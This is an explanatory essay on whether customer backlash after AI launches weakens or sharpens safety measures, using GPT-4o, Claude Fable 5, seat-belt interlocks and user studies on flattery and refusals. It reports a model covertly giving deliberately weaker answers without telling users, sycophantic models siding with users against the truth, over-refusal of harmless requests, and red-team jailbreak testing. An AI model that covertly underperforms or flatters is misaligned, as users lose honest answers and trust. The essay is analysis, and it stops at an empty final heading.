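# How customer backlash selects which safety measures survive after a model launch

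## What counts as a safety measure, a backlash and a reversal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, an older model that some users relied on for work or companionship. Those users protested so loudly that OpenAI promised within days to bring it back, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts.

Similar things have happened at other AI companies. A company launches a model with a new restriction, or without something customers wanted, customers object, and the company reverses its decision, sometimes within a week. The worry is that this commercial feedback removes safety measures that work but inconvenience users, while leaving in place those that barely affect users and do little for safety.

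A safety measure is anything a company adds to a model or product to prevent harm, such as a filter, refusal rule, age limit, monitoring rule or warning. A backlash is open, concentrated objection after a launch, through posts, petitions, poor ratings, cancellations or pressure from business customers. Quiet dissatisfaction isn't backlash, though it may influence a company just as much. A reversal happens when a company withdraws or changes something it has just introduced.

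By these definitions, the GPT-4o episode was clearly a backlash and a reversal, but it is less clear whether OpenAI reversed a safety measure. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a better product, not as a protection. But it also described GPT-5 as less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Removing GPT-4o may therefore have protected some people, even though that wasn't the stated purpose.

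### How a company changes a chatbot after launch

The deepest change is retraining. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company retrains GPT-4o. Engineers take a base model and train it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A candidate model then goes through automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety checks and finally an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares how those users behave. OpenAI released five such major updates in roughly GPT-4o's first year.

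Editing the system instructions is much quicker. These instructions are text that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. When the April 2025 update made GPT-4o badly sycophantic, OpenAI rewrote the instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and flag those that look dangerous. Switching one off or changing its threshold for flagging is presumably quick, but teaching it finer distinctions takes longer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting and retraining the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, a model it had released in June 2026.

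A company can also change which model answers a query. GPT-5 launched with a router, which sends each query to either a fast model or a slower one built for reasoning, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). The router is trained partly on when users switch models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the model's technical and safety document. The router was faulty at launch, and OpenAI gave users manual settings within a week, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported. Anthropic uses routing as a protection. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it, so the user doesn't get a refusal. This is called a fallback.

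Access rules determine who can use which models or features, and on what terms. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes a rule based on age. Closing access can take effect immediately, while building a new access arrangement can take months. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

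Model retirement, also called deprecation, is the withdrawal of an older model from users. A company can reverse it quickly if it still has the model ready to run. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI changed course within 24 hours.

Fast changes are mostly blunt. A company facing a backlash in launch week can drop a threshold, rewrite a paragraph of instructions or bring back an old model, but it can't retrain a classifier that quickly to tell a virology student from a weapons maker. How a measure is classified therefore depends on when someone counts it. Someone counting in June 2026 would have recorded Fable 5's block on biology questions as a strict measure that survived complaints, but by August they would have recorded it as one that Anthropic had improved.

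### Cost to the user and protective value

A burdensome protection is a measure that users notice because it blocks, slows, exposes or removes something they want. Often the burden comes from false positives, which are harmless requests that the measure blocks. (False negatives are harmful requests that it lets through.) Even without a classifier, a model can over-refuse, which means it habitually declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A cosmetic measure places little burden on users and has little or no demonstrated protective effect. Measures exist with all four combinations of high or low burden and high or low protective value.

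Fable 5's original biology classifier inconvenienced legitimate users and, as far as anyone can tell, reduced the risk of misuse. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including those from people asking about their own lab results, and expected these users to be annoyed. The company's assessments had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

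A second Fable 5 classifier also burdened users, but with much less safety benefit. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also gave the same demonstration task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight completed it. Blocking something that eight other models will do adds little safety, though the classifier may stop other things too, and Anthropic had an interest in playing the incident down.

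Protection can also require little compute and few refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which a small check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while an earlier system had refused 0.38%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. No tester found a jailbreak that produced answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give.

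The label "This chatbot is AI, not human" is a good candidate for a cosmetic measure. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw the label above the chat throughout, and some saw no label. The label had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how sure they were that they were right, or how willing they were to reconcile. Blunter labels, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered trust a little, but the chatbot's advice still influenced people.

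Lawmakers still like such labels. New York requires companion apps, which are chatbots built for ongoing friendship, romance or role-play, to remind users at least every three hours that they are chatting with a machine. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher interviewed in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), sees no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment and thinks they could distress isolated people. If so, the reminders are a small burden for most users but a larger one for a few.

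How much protection a measure has demonstrated, and so its place on the protective scale, depends partly on how easy it is to study. A banner is easy to test, because a researcher can show it to half the participants and hide it from the rest. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists more studies of warnings and disclaimers, including one of medical students who did or did not see ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. Researchers can't run the same kind of trial on a bioweapons filter, because the event it is meant to prevent is very rare and leaving a control group unfiltered would be reckless. The evidence for these filters comes from capability tests and staged attacks, most of them run by the company itself.

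### Withdrawn, loosened, sharpened or made visible

In an invented example, a filter receives 10,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, and blocks 500 of the harmless and 9 of the harmful. Users complain. The company could withdraw the filter, which would let everything through. It could loosen the filter, so that it blocks 100 harmless requests but only 6 harmful ones. Or it could sharpen the filter, so that it blocks 100 harmless requests and still catches 9 harmful ones. Complaints would fall equally whether the company loosened or sharpened the filter, and only someone who counted the harmful requests that got through could tell which it had done.

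The record is hard to interpret because companies tend to publish only the effects that users can see. Anthropic's August 2026 update to the biology classifier cut fallbacks by about 85%, and Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use material. We have only the company's word that this was a sharpening, since the announcement doesn't give the rate of missed harmful requests before or after the update.

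*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system instructions affect how readily a model refuses overall more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The instructions it examines range from vague appeals to put safety first to explicit rules about what to refuse and when to ask a clarifying question. If the finding carries over to commercial chatbots, a hurried edit to the instructions will usually make the model refuse more or less often, but will rarely make it better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

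Sometimes a company keeps the measure and only stops hiding it. Fable 5 launched with a restriction on requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. The model would deliberately give less effective answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the outcry and the company's apology a day after the launch. Anthropic kept the restriction but promised that flagged requests would now openly fall back to an older model, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The restriction may even have become more of a nuisance, since Anthropic explained that it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly than visible ones.

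Other headlines also blur the difference between withdrawing a measure and changing it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it could spot misuse spread over many sessions. Many of those customers were used to zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider stores none of their prompts or outputs. After they objected, Anthropic changed the requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described this as a withdrawal. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported more precisely that Anthropic still requires monitoring but lets customers hold the data in their own cloud accounts. The change is a sharpening if detection works as well as before, but partly a loosening if detection suffers because Anthropic's staff no longer have to review what the system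 flags. No published figures show which is the case.

### Where the pressure comes from

Consumers got GPT-4o back by complaining in public, and one angry Reddit post collected 10,000 upvotes. Business customers rarely need to complain in public. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes redesigning the data-retention rule with more than 100 of them, including the largest US banks. Competitors also add pressure by offering alternatives. Anthropic had written in a risk report that it expected the rule to be unpopular and a danger to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Days later, OpenAI previewed a safety system that needed no retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

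People who aren't customers also push for changes. Parents' groups, which want more protection, have linked chatbots to the deaths of teenagers, and Campos-Castillo credits them and news coverage with moving state and federal leaders to consider rules. Governments can order a change, as with the export controls of June 2026. Pressure from staff and investors is harder to see from outside. A former Anthropic employee was among the public critics of the hidden restriction. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing about a week before the launch, but Goldman reports no demand from investors for a change.

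Only pressure from consumers and business customers counts as backlash as defined above. Its role in a reversal can be hard to identify because several groups often apply pressure at once, and a company that gives in to a regulator may still credit user feedback for the change.

### What evidence the claim needs

To show that backlash selects against effective protections, researchers would need to know how much each measure protected people before the complaints and how much its replacement protected them afterwards. The most useful comparison is between burdensome measures that work and burdensome measures that don't. If both kinds are withdrawn equally often, customers are selecting on burden alone, and safety suffers only to the extent that protection is burdensome. Finding that effective measures with little burden survive as reliably as cosmetic ones would support the same conclusion.

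A study would also need to separate the effect of complaints from other causes. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it was already working on reducing false positives, so the August improvement to the biology classifier might have happened without any complaints. OpenAI (2026) attributed GPT-4o's return to feedback from some paying subscribers, who wanted more time to adapt and missed the model's warmth. That is fairly direct evidence of customer pressure, but the faulty router had also made GPT-5 look worse than it was. A better test would compare similar measures, only some of which drew protests.

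The most important cases to include would be the measures nobody protested against, which a collection of famous reversals leaves out. In political science, Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, examined the problem of studying only cases in which the outcome of interest occurred. Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. *Insights and Pitfalls* adds that this selection bias should worry even researchers who do not want to generalise from their cases.

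The distortion can be large. If companies made 100 safety changes and reversed 10, and the press covered 9 of the reversals but only 2 of the 90 changes that stood, press reports would show 9 reversals in 11 cases. That is a rate of 82%, when the true rate is 10%. GPT-4o is a real example of the same pattern. Of its five major updates in its first year, people remember the one that OpenAI rolled back.

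Cosmetic measures are missing for a different reason. Hardly anyone protests against a banner, so the finding that banners survive backlash is close to true by definition. Hidden measures can also be missing, because customers can't object to what they don't know about. Fable 5's hidden restriction affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, and there would have been no backlash to record if nobody had read that paragraph.

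## Why complaints could weaken protections or sharpen them

Just as customers can't object to a restriction they don't know about, people can't defend a protection if they don't know it has helped them. The argument that backlash weakens safety measures starts there. It has four premises:

1. A user who gets a refusal knows about it at once and can complain.
2. Someone whom a safety measure has spared from harm almost never learns of it.
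3. Companies respond to what they can count. Complaints and cancellations are easy to count, and harms that didn't happen are not.
4. Loosening a filter is quicker and cheaper than sharpening it.

The first three premises imply only that companies will try to annoy their users less. They could do that by making their filters more accurate, which would leave nobody worse off. The conclusion that fewer complaints will mean less protection depends on the fourth premise, which is the most open to dispute.

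### Who complains, and what companies count

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing the product (voice). He generally assumed that only loyal customers give anything up by leaving, whereas complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money. He later added that people can come to experience the effort of complaining as a benefit, as they may when they join a popular thread of complaints.

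*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested these ideas on tweets to major US airlines. Passengers tweeted more when service got worse, and the paper's model implies that customers are more likely to complain when a few companies dominate a market. Only a few companies make the most capable chatbots, so their customers should complain fairly readily.

Customers who leave or complain can alert a company to a problem they notice, such as a late plane, but not to a harm that its filter prevented. If a model refuses to write a convincing scam email, the pensioner who would have received it never finds out, and so has nothing to post about. The pensioner may not be a customer either, in which case there is no subscription to cancel.

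The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, as Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* shows. He used the term entrepreneurial politics for cases where a few bear the costs and many share the benefits, because such a policy usually needs somebody to take up the cause of the many. OpenStax's *Special interest politics* gives the example of a clean-air rule that would cost ten large companies $8 million each and be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. No citizen will lobby very hard for $10, even though the benefits total $3.4 billion, more than 40 times the costs.

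The United States has strict clean-air laws, which this logic can't fully explain. Melnick, a professor of American politics, explains that the logic implies lawmaking will systematically neglect people who want clean air. Wilson was also sceptical of the more cynical theories of regulation and sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test them, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*.

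Wilson's scheme fits business customers better than consumers. A bank that can't use a model without breaking its own data rules has a lot at stake and a contract to bargain over. A person with one blocked biology question has very little at stake, and gains influence only if thousands of others are annoyed at the same time and in the same place. It also matters who would suffer the harm. The potential victims of a bioweapon that nobody has built are an extremely diffuse group, whereas the parents of a teenager who died after confiding in a chatbot know who they are and can organise. If the argument is right, backlash should most weaken protections against rare harms to strangers.

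The third premise concerns what happens inside the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In a simple version, the worker divides attention between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer pays a fixed wage, plus α₁ for each unit of measured effort on the first task and α₂ for each unit on the second. The worker's burden depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so moving an hour from the second task to the first adds no burden and earns an extra α₁ − α₂. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first task draws attention away from the second. They had in mind a real dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill whatever the exam covered.

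At an AI company, the easily measured task would be reducing complaints, and the hard-to-measure one would be stopping rare harms. Engineers whose managers look at a chart of false positives every week will work on false positives, however much they care about safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer can address this problem by weakening the bonus for the measured task, sometimes to a flat wage, or by giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could set up a team that is responsible only for harmful requests that get through, and let it veto changes to a filter.

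The problem is probably smaller than the model implies, because companies can stage attacks to estimate how much their filters miss. But someone has to decide to run those tests, while complaints arrive every day.

### The same improvement from two different filters

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests in a week, 10 of them harmful. (All numbers here are invented.) A filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. That is some 1,100 false positives per catch. The ratio is so high mostly because harmful requests are so rare, though it makes the filter sound absurdly strict. If 1,000 of the million requests had been harmful, the same filter would have produced only about 11 false positives per catch.

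If users complain that a filter blocks harmless requests, for example, the company could cut these false positives by 85% in two ways. It could loosen the filter, which might then catch only 6 of 10 harmful requests instead of 9, or it could make the filter better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so that it still catches 9.

| | Original | Loosened | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
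| False positives as a share of harmless requests | 1% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Harmful requests caught | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Harmful requests let through | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| False positives per catch | 1,100 | 250 | 170 |

As with the smaller filter described earlier, users see the same improvement whether the filter was loosened or sharpened, and the people whose harmful requests now get through won't complain. The company's own traffic figures barely distinguish the two, because the loosened filter blocks 1,506 requests and the sharpened one 1,509, and a total of that size would vary by about 40 from week to week by chance alone. On one obvious measure of efficiency, false positives per harmful request caught, the loosened filter even looks much better than the original.

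The company could easily tell a loosened filter from a sharpened one by testing each on 100 requests it knows to be harmful. The loosened filter would catch about 60 and the sharpened one about 90. Ordinary users can't run that test, and even the company's result would be only as good as its collection of harmful requests, which may not resemble what a determined attacker would send.

Loosening a safeguard can be the right choice. Here it avoids 8,500 false positives and lets through 3 more harmful requests, so it is worthwhile if each harmful request does less damage than about 2,800 false positives. That is surely the case if the requests are for offensive limericks, but surely not if they are for serious help with a pathogen.

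But the company doesn't face all of this trade-off. Suppose each false positive costs it $1 in lost business, and it expects to pay for only 1% of any damage its model contributes to. Loosening would then be profitable as long as each missed request did less than about $283,000 of damage. If the company had to pay for all of the damage, the limit would be about $2,800.

### Why a company might be right to give in

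The opposite argument also starts from the 10,000 false positives. Before a launch, a company can test its filter only on harmless requests its staff have thought of or collected. Customers then ask about things nobody anticipated, and their complaints show which harmless requests the filter blocks. Engineers can retrain it on those cases. On this view, complaints make the filter more accurate, and a company that ignored them would annoy people for years without protecting anyone better.

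This is a strong argument, with one weakness. Complaints reveal only one kind of error. If engineers add thousands of wrongly blocked requests to the training data but no new harmful ones, the filter may just learn to block less. (Some of the people who complain will also be lying about why they asked.)

Over-blocking can also weaken protection by driving people to less protected products. Suppose the original filter is so irritating that 4 of the 10 harmful requests go to a rival with no filter. The original then catches 90% of the remaining 6, or 5.4 on average, which is fewer than the loosened filter would catch if everyone stayed. In this example, the original filter catches fewer harmful requests than the loosened one once it drives away more than a third of them.

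Loosening a safety measure to keep users from leaving for a less protected rival makes the most sense when the measure protects the users themselves, as limits on flattery do, because users who leave still face the risk elsewhere. It makes less sense for measures against misuse. A would-be attacker refused by the loosened filter can still try an unfiltered rival, so keeping such people as customers prevents less harm than a simple calculation suggests.

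Reputation, liability and law can also discourage a company from loosening protections. If its chatbot helped cause a disaster, it might lose far more than it ever lost by annoying customers, and the more of the damage it expects to pay for, the less it gains from loosening. Customers may also want safety. *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety* (Waters, Macnabb and Brown, 1998) recounts how US carmakers in the 1960s argued that compulsory seat belts would reduce sales. Sales held up, and the new safety features became selling points.

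Law doesn't fully offset customers' focus on visible faults, because regulators also find those faults easier to act on. Congress created the US auto-safety regulator in 1966 to force carmakers to adopt safer technology. By the mid-1980s, the regulator had largely given up writing rules and was recalling defective cars instead, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. It had lost badly when carmakers challenged its rules in court, but judges had embraced its recalls.

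### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

The best historical precedent for the bias also comes from that regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). From August 15, 1973, NHTSA required new cars without airbags or other automatic protection to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up.

The interlock increased belt use, at least at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a survey at 138 sites in which 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. A second survey, in 19 cities, found rates of 67% and 28%, respectively.

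Many drivers hated the seat belt interlock. Some complaints were, in effect, about false positives, because the interlock broke down and also stopped people who only wanted to let the engine idle. In *Ed Bobit's Publisher's Page*, a hostile trade magazine column, Bobit (1973) reported General Motors engineers' estimate that up to 3% of the systems could fail, and said failures were causing countless service calls and tows. But more reliable interlocks wouldn't have satisfied everyone, since people also objected to being forced to wear belts. In *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, President Gerald Ford (1974) called the system "intensely unpopular" and an unacceptable intrusion by government, while urging all Americans to wear their belts.

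The law Ford signed ended the interlock requirement after just over 14 months. It barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. NHTSA switched to a chime and a light lasting four to eight seconds, then studied the new reminder in rental cars leaving Phoenix airport. Of the drivers who got the reminder, 13.1% wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those who got none.

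That short chime is still the legal minimum. Congress lifted the eight-second limit in 2012, but the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* (2013) still bars NHTSA from requiring an interlock. NHTSA (2025) adopted a rule requiring longer warnings. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) delayed compliance until September 2028 after carmakers asked for more time.

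The measure that doubled belt use lasted little more than a year, while the one with no measurable effect has lasted half a century. This is a clear example of the bias, though the rest of the story fits it less neatly.

Many motorists had disconnected the interlock, so it was already losing its effect when Congress ended the requirement. The Transportation Research Board concludes more generally that if a device is intrusive enough, people will disable it, buy something else or turn to politics, and its effect may fall to zero. Waters and colleagues think the interlock probably created as much resentment of seat belts as it did converts. NHTSA had some warning, because a third of drivers in a rental-car trial it funded before the requirement said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

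Burdensome protection also came back as laws requiring people to wear seat belts. New York passed the first such state law in 1984, and most other states followed. Belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992. Canada, which never required the interlock, had adopted such laws years earlier.

The weakness of the legally required chime matters less than it seems, because by the 2022 model year about 93% of new cars had an audible seat-belt warning that lasted at least a minute and a half, far longer than the law required. Safety ratings probably helped, since Europe's main car-rating programme has given points for good reminders since 2002. The ratings are close to a remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would suggest, because they measured a neglected benefit and gave carmakers a reason to pursue it.

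Opinion may also depend on design. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reported a study of modern interlocks in which only 32% of participants favoured one that blocks the ignition. More than half said they would support one that blocks the gearshift over the other types. A gearshift interlock presumably lets unbelted drivers start the engine and idle, which removes one of the old false positives, but still stops them from driving.

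The comparison with chatbots fails in several ways. NHTSA's rule bound every carmaker, so drivers had to complain to Congress. An AI company can loosen its own filter overnight, and its customers can switch to a rival in minutes, so backlash should work much faster. Users also have even less reason to put up with a misuse filter than drivers had to put up with belts, because the filter protects strangers and belts mainly protect the wearer.

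AI companies have much more room than NHTSA had to reduce complaints without losing protection. Most drivers in 1973 didn't wear belts, so the interlock mostly inconvenienced the people it was designed to change, whereas a misuse filter mostly inconveniences people who meant no harm. However, AI companies will find it harder to show that they haven't lost protection, because researchers could count belts at a junction but nobody can count the attacks a filter has prevented.

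### Predictions that separate the two accounts

The two accounts differ most directly over the share of harmful requests that get through. After a company changes its protections in response to complaints, that share should rise if complaints weaken protections, and stay level or fall if complaints sharpen them. If the company doesn't publish the figure, that is weak evidence either way, because publishing it might help attackers.

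Timing is easier for outsiders to observe. Sharpening a filter takes weeks, so a company doing that would likely either keep the current filter until the better version is ready or loosen it temporarily and tighten it later. A quick loosening that the company never revisits is consistent with a bias toward weakening protections.

The accounts also differ on which false positives get fixed. A company that wants an accurate filter should fix errors whether or not the affected users complain. If it fixes only the errors behind the loudest complaints, it is probably trying to reduce complaints.

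Finally, if complaints weaken protections because beneficiaries don't know they have benefited, then among equally annoying protections, those that prevent harms with identifiable victims, such as harm to children, should survive better than those that prevent rare harms to strangers. If complaints mainly help companies find mistakes, it shouldn't matter who the victims are, and companies should mostly drop protections that weren't working.

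## Experiments on which chatbot behaviour users reward

Both accounts assume that protection annoys people. Researchers can check this by giving randomly chosen people more or less protective versions of a chatbot and asking them to rate it. They have mostly tested two kinds of protection: telling users things they don't want to hear, and refusing requests.

### Advice that takes the user's side

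Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026; preprint 2025). They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

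The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such quarrels and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved.

People who got the flattering version in the live chat rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and trusted it more by about the same amount. They also rated their likelihood of coming back 0.61 points higher, a 13% increase in the average score. They felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined quarrels, willingness to make amends fell further, by 21% and 28%. In letters to the other person,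 75% of participants who had got the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had got the flattering one.

These experiments compared a flattering chatbot with one that criticised users, so they cannot show whether people reward flattery or only punish criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, got closer to a neutral chatbot by using a second pass of the model to remove any validating language. They had 500 people chat briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions, then choose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. So flattery attracts people even when the alternative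 isn't critical, though nearly half preferred another version.

The harm also looks smaller with the neutral comparison. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. So some of the effect in the earlier experiments may have come from criticism making people apologetic. However, Cheng and colleagues asked about a different outcome, willingness to repair the relationship.

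Some drawbacks of a flattering chatbot may only appear later, so a user who rates a single answer can't take them into account. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with one of the three chatbots every other day. Those with the flattering version felt increasingly understood by it, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

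### More flattery doesn't earn more approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how much flattery people want. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter users mildly and one to flatter them strongly, and left the fourth unchanged.

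Users rated the accuracy-first version lower than the unmodified model for both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Neither flattering version scored significantly better than the unmodified one. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing the model towards wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified model, 45% for the mildly flattering version and 9% for the strongly flattering one.

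Approval therefore seems to level off at about the amount of flattery models already provide, so a company would lose ratings by removing some but gain nothing by adding more. That would help explain why users objected both to the excessively flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and to the less flattering GPT-5. The experiment had only about 50 people per version, though, so it could easily have missed small differences.

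The experiment also doesn't show what people disliked. The instruction to put accuracy first probably changed both the model's tone and how readily it disagreed, and Naveed and Fain didn't separate the two. A company could improve the tone without making the model less candid, which would be a kind of sharpening, but that wouldn't help if people simply dislike being contradicted. The accuracy test used different conversations from the ones people rated, so nobody in the experiment knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one.

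Candour had no measurable benefit in Naveed and Fain's second experiment either. They had 198 people revise emails with feedback from the same four versions, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

### Refusals and how to word them

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate eight chatbot answers each. The questions sounded harmless, such as how to light a fire without matches. Participants had to imagine either an innocent motive for asking (a camping trip) or a malicious one (destroying evidence). They then saw one of five kinds of answer. One kind, the partial answer, covered the subject in general terms, with no usable details and no notice that anything had been withheld. Another, the redirection, combined a refusal with a safer, related alternative.

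These are average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the estimates that Zheng and colleagues published:

| Type of answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again | Ethically appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 | 5.96 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 | 5.34 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 | 4.25 |
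| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 | 3.60 |

Satisfaction was 3.45 points lower after a bare refusal than after a full answer. Giving a reason for the refusal recovered 0.77 of those points, or 22%, so roughly a fifth of the dissatisfaction came from the curt wording and most of the rest from not getting an answer. Partial answers recovered 59%, partly because they gave people some of what they had asked for. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024), which also found that brief denials frustrated people more than informative ones.

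People may like partial answers because they don't notice what is missing, so such answers may not be an easy way to keep a protection without drawing complaints. Participants rated these vague answers as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason (4.41 against 4.25). Fable 5's users were much less forgiving when they learned that the model was deliberately giving weaker answers to some requests. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether a partial answer would hinder someone with bad intentions.

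Zheng and colleagues' estimates, added up for each combination of motive and answer, imply that a bare refusal lowered satisfaction more for people with innocent motives (about 3.9 points) than for people with malicious ones (3.0). They conclude the opposite, that people with malicious motives took refusals worse. Their regression includes a separate term for whether the chatbot treated the request correctly, which motive and type of answer already determine, so reading any one estimate alone is misleading. If users are somewhat angrier when a refusal is a mistake, their complaints can give a company some information about where its filter goes wrong.

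Even participants assigned a malicious motive rated a full answer as more ethically appropriate than a bare refusal, by about 1.7 points. That may be because they were only playing a part, or because refusing to discuss camping fires seems silly whatever the motive. The results are better evidence about over-refusal than about refusing to help someone build a weapon.

People also find a false answer more satisfying than a bare refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 factual questions. Some answers were correct, others were false, and most groups also saw a few refusals, which were meant to prevent misinformation, not misuse. Participants rated their satisfaction with bare refusals at about 1.2 out of 5. They rated false answers about 1.5 points higher, even though they judged them less accurate than the correct ones.

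Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. When the chatbot refused two of 18 requests, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Participants also didn't think the chatbot's remaining answers were any more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused. But participants had no stake in the answers, and people who had acted on a false one might have felt differently.

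The chatbots in both studies refused far more often than a good modern filter does. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, half of the answers each person saw were refusals or partial answers, whereas the improved Anthropic classifier described earlier flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, two explained refusals in 18 answers lowered average satisfaction across all the answers by only 0.16 points out of 5. At a rate of 0.05%, a company would hardly see a change in its average rating unless the refusals kept falling on the same people, as they did on biologists using Fable 5.

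### What people say they want

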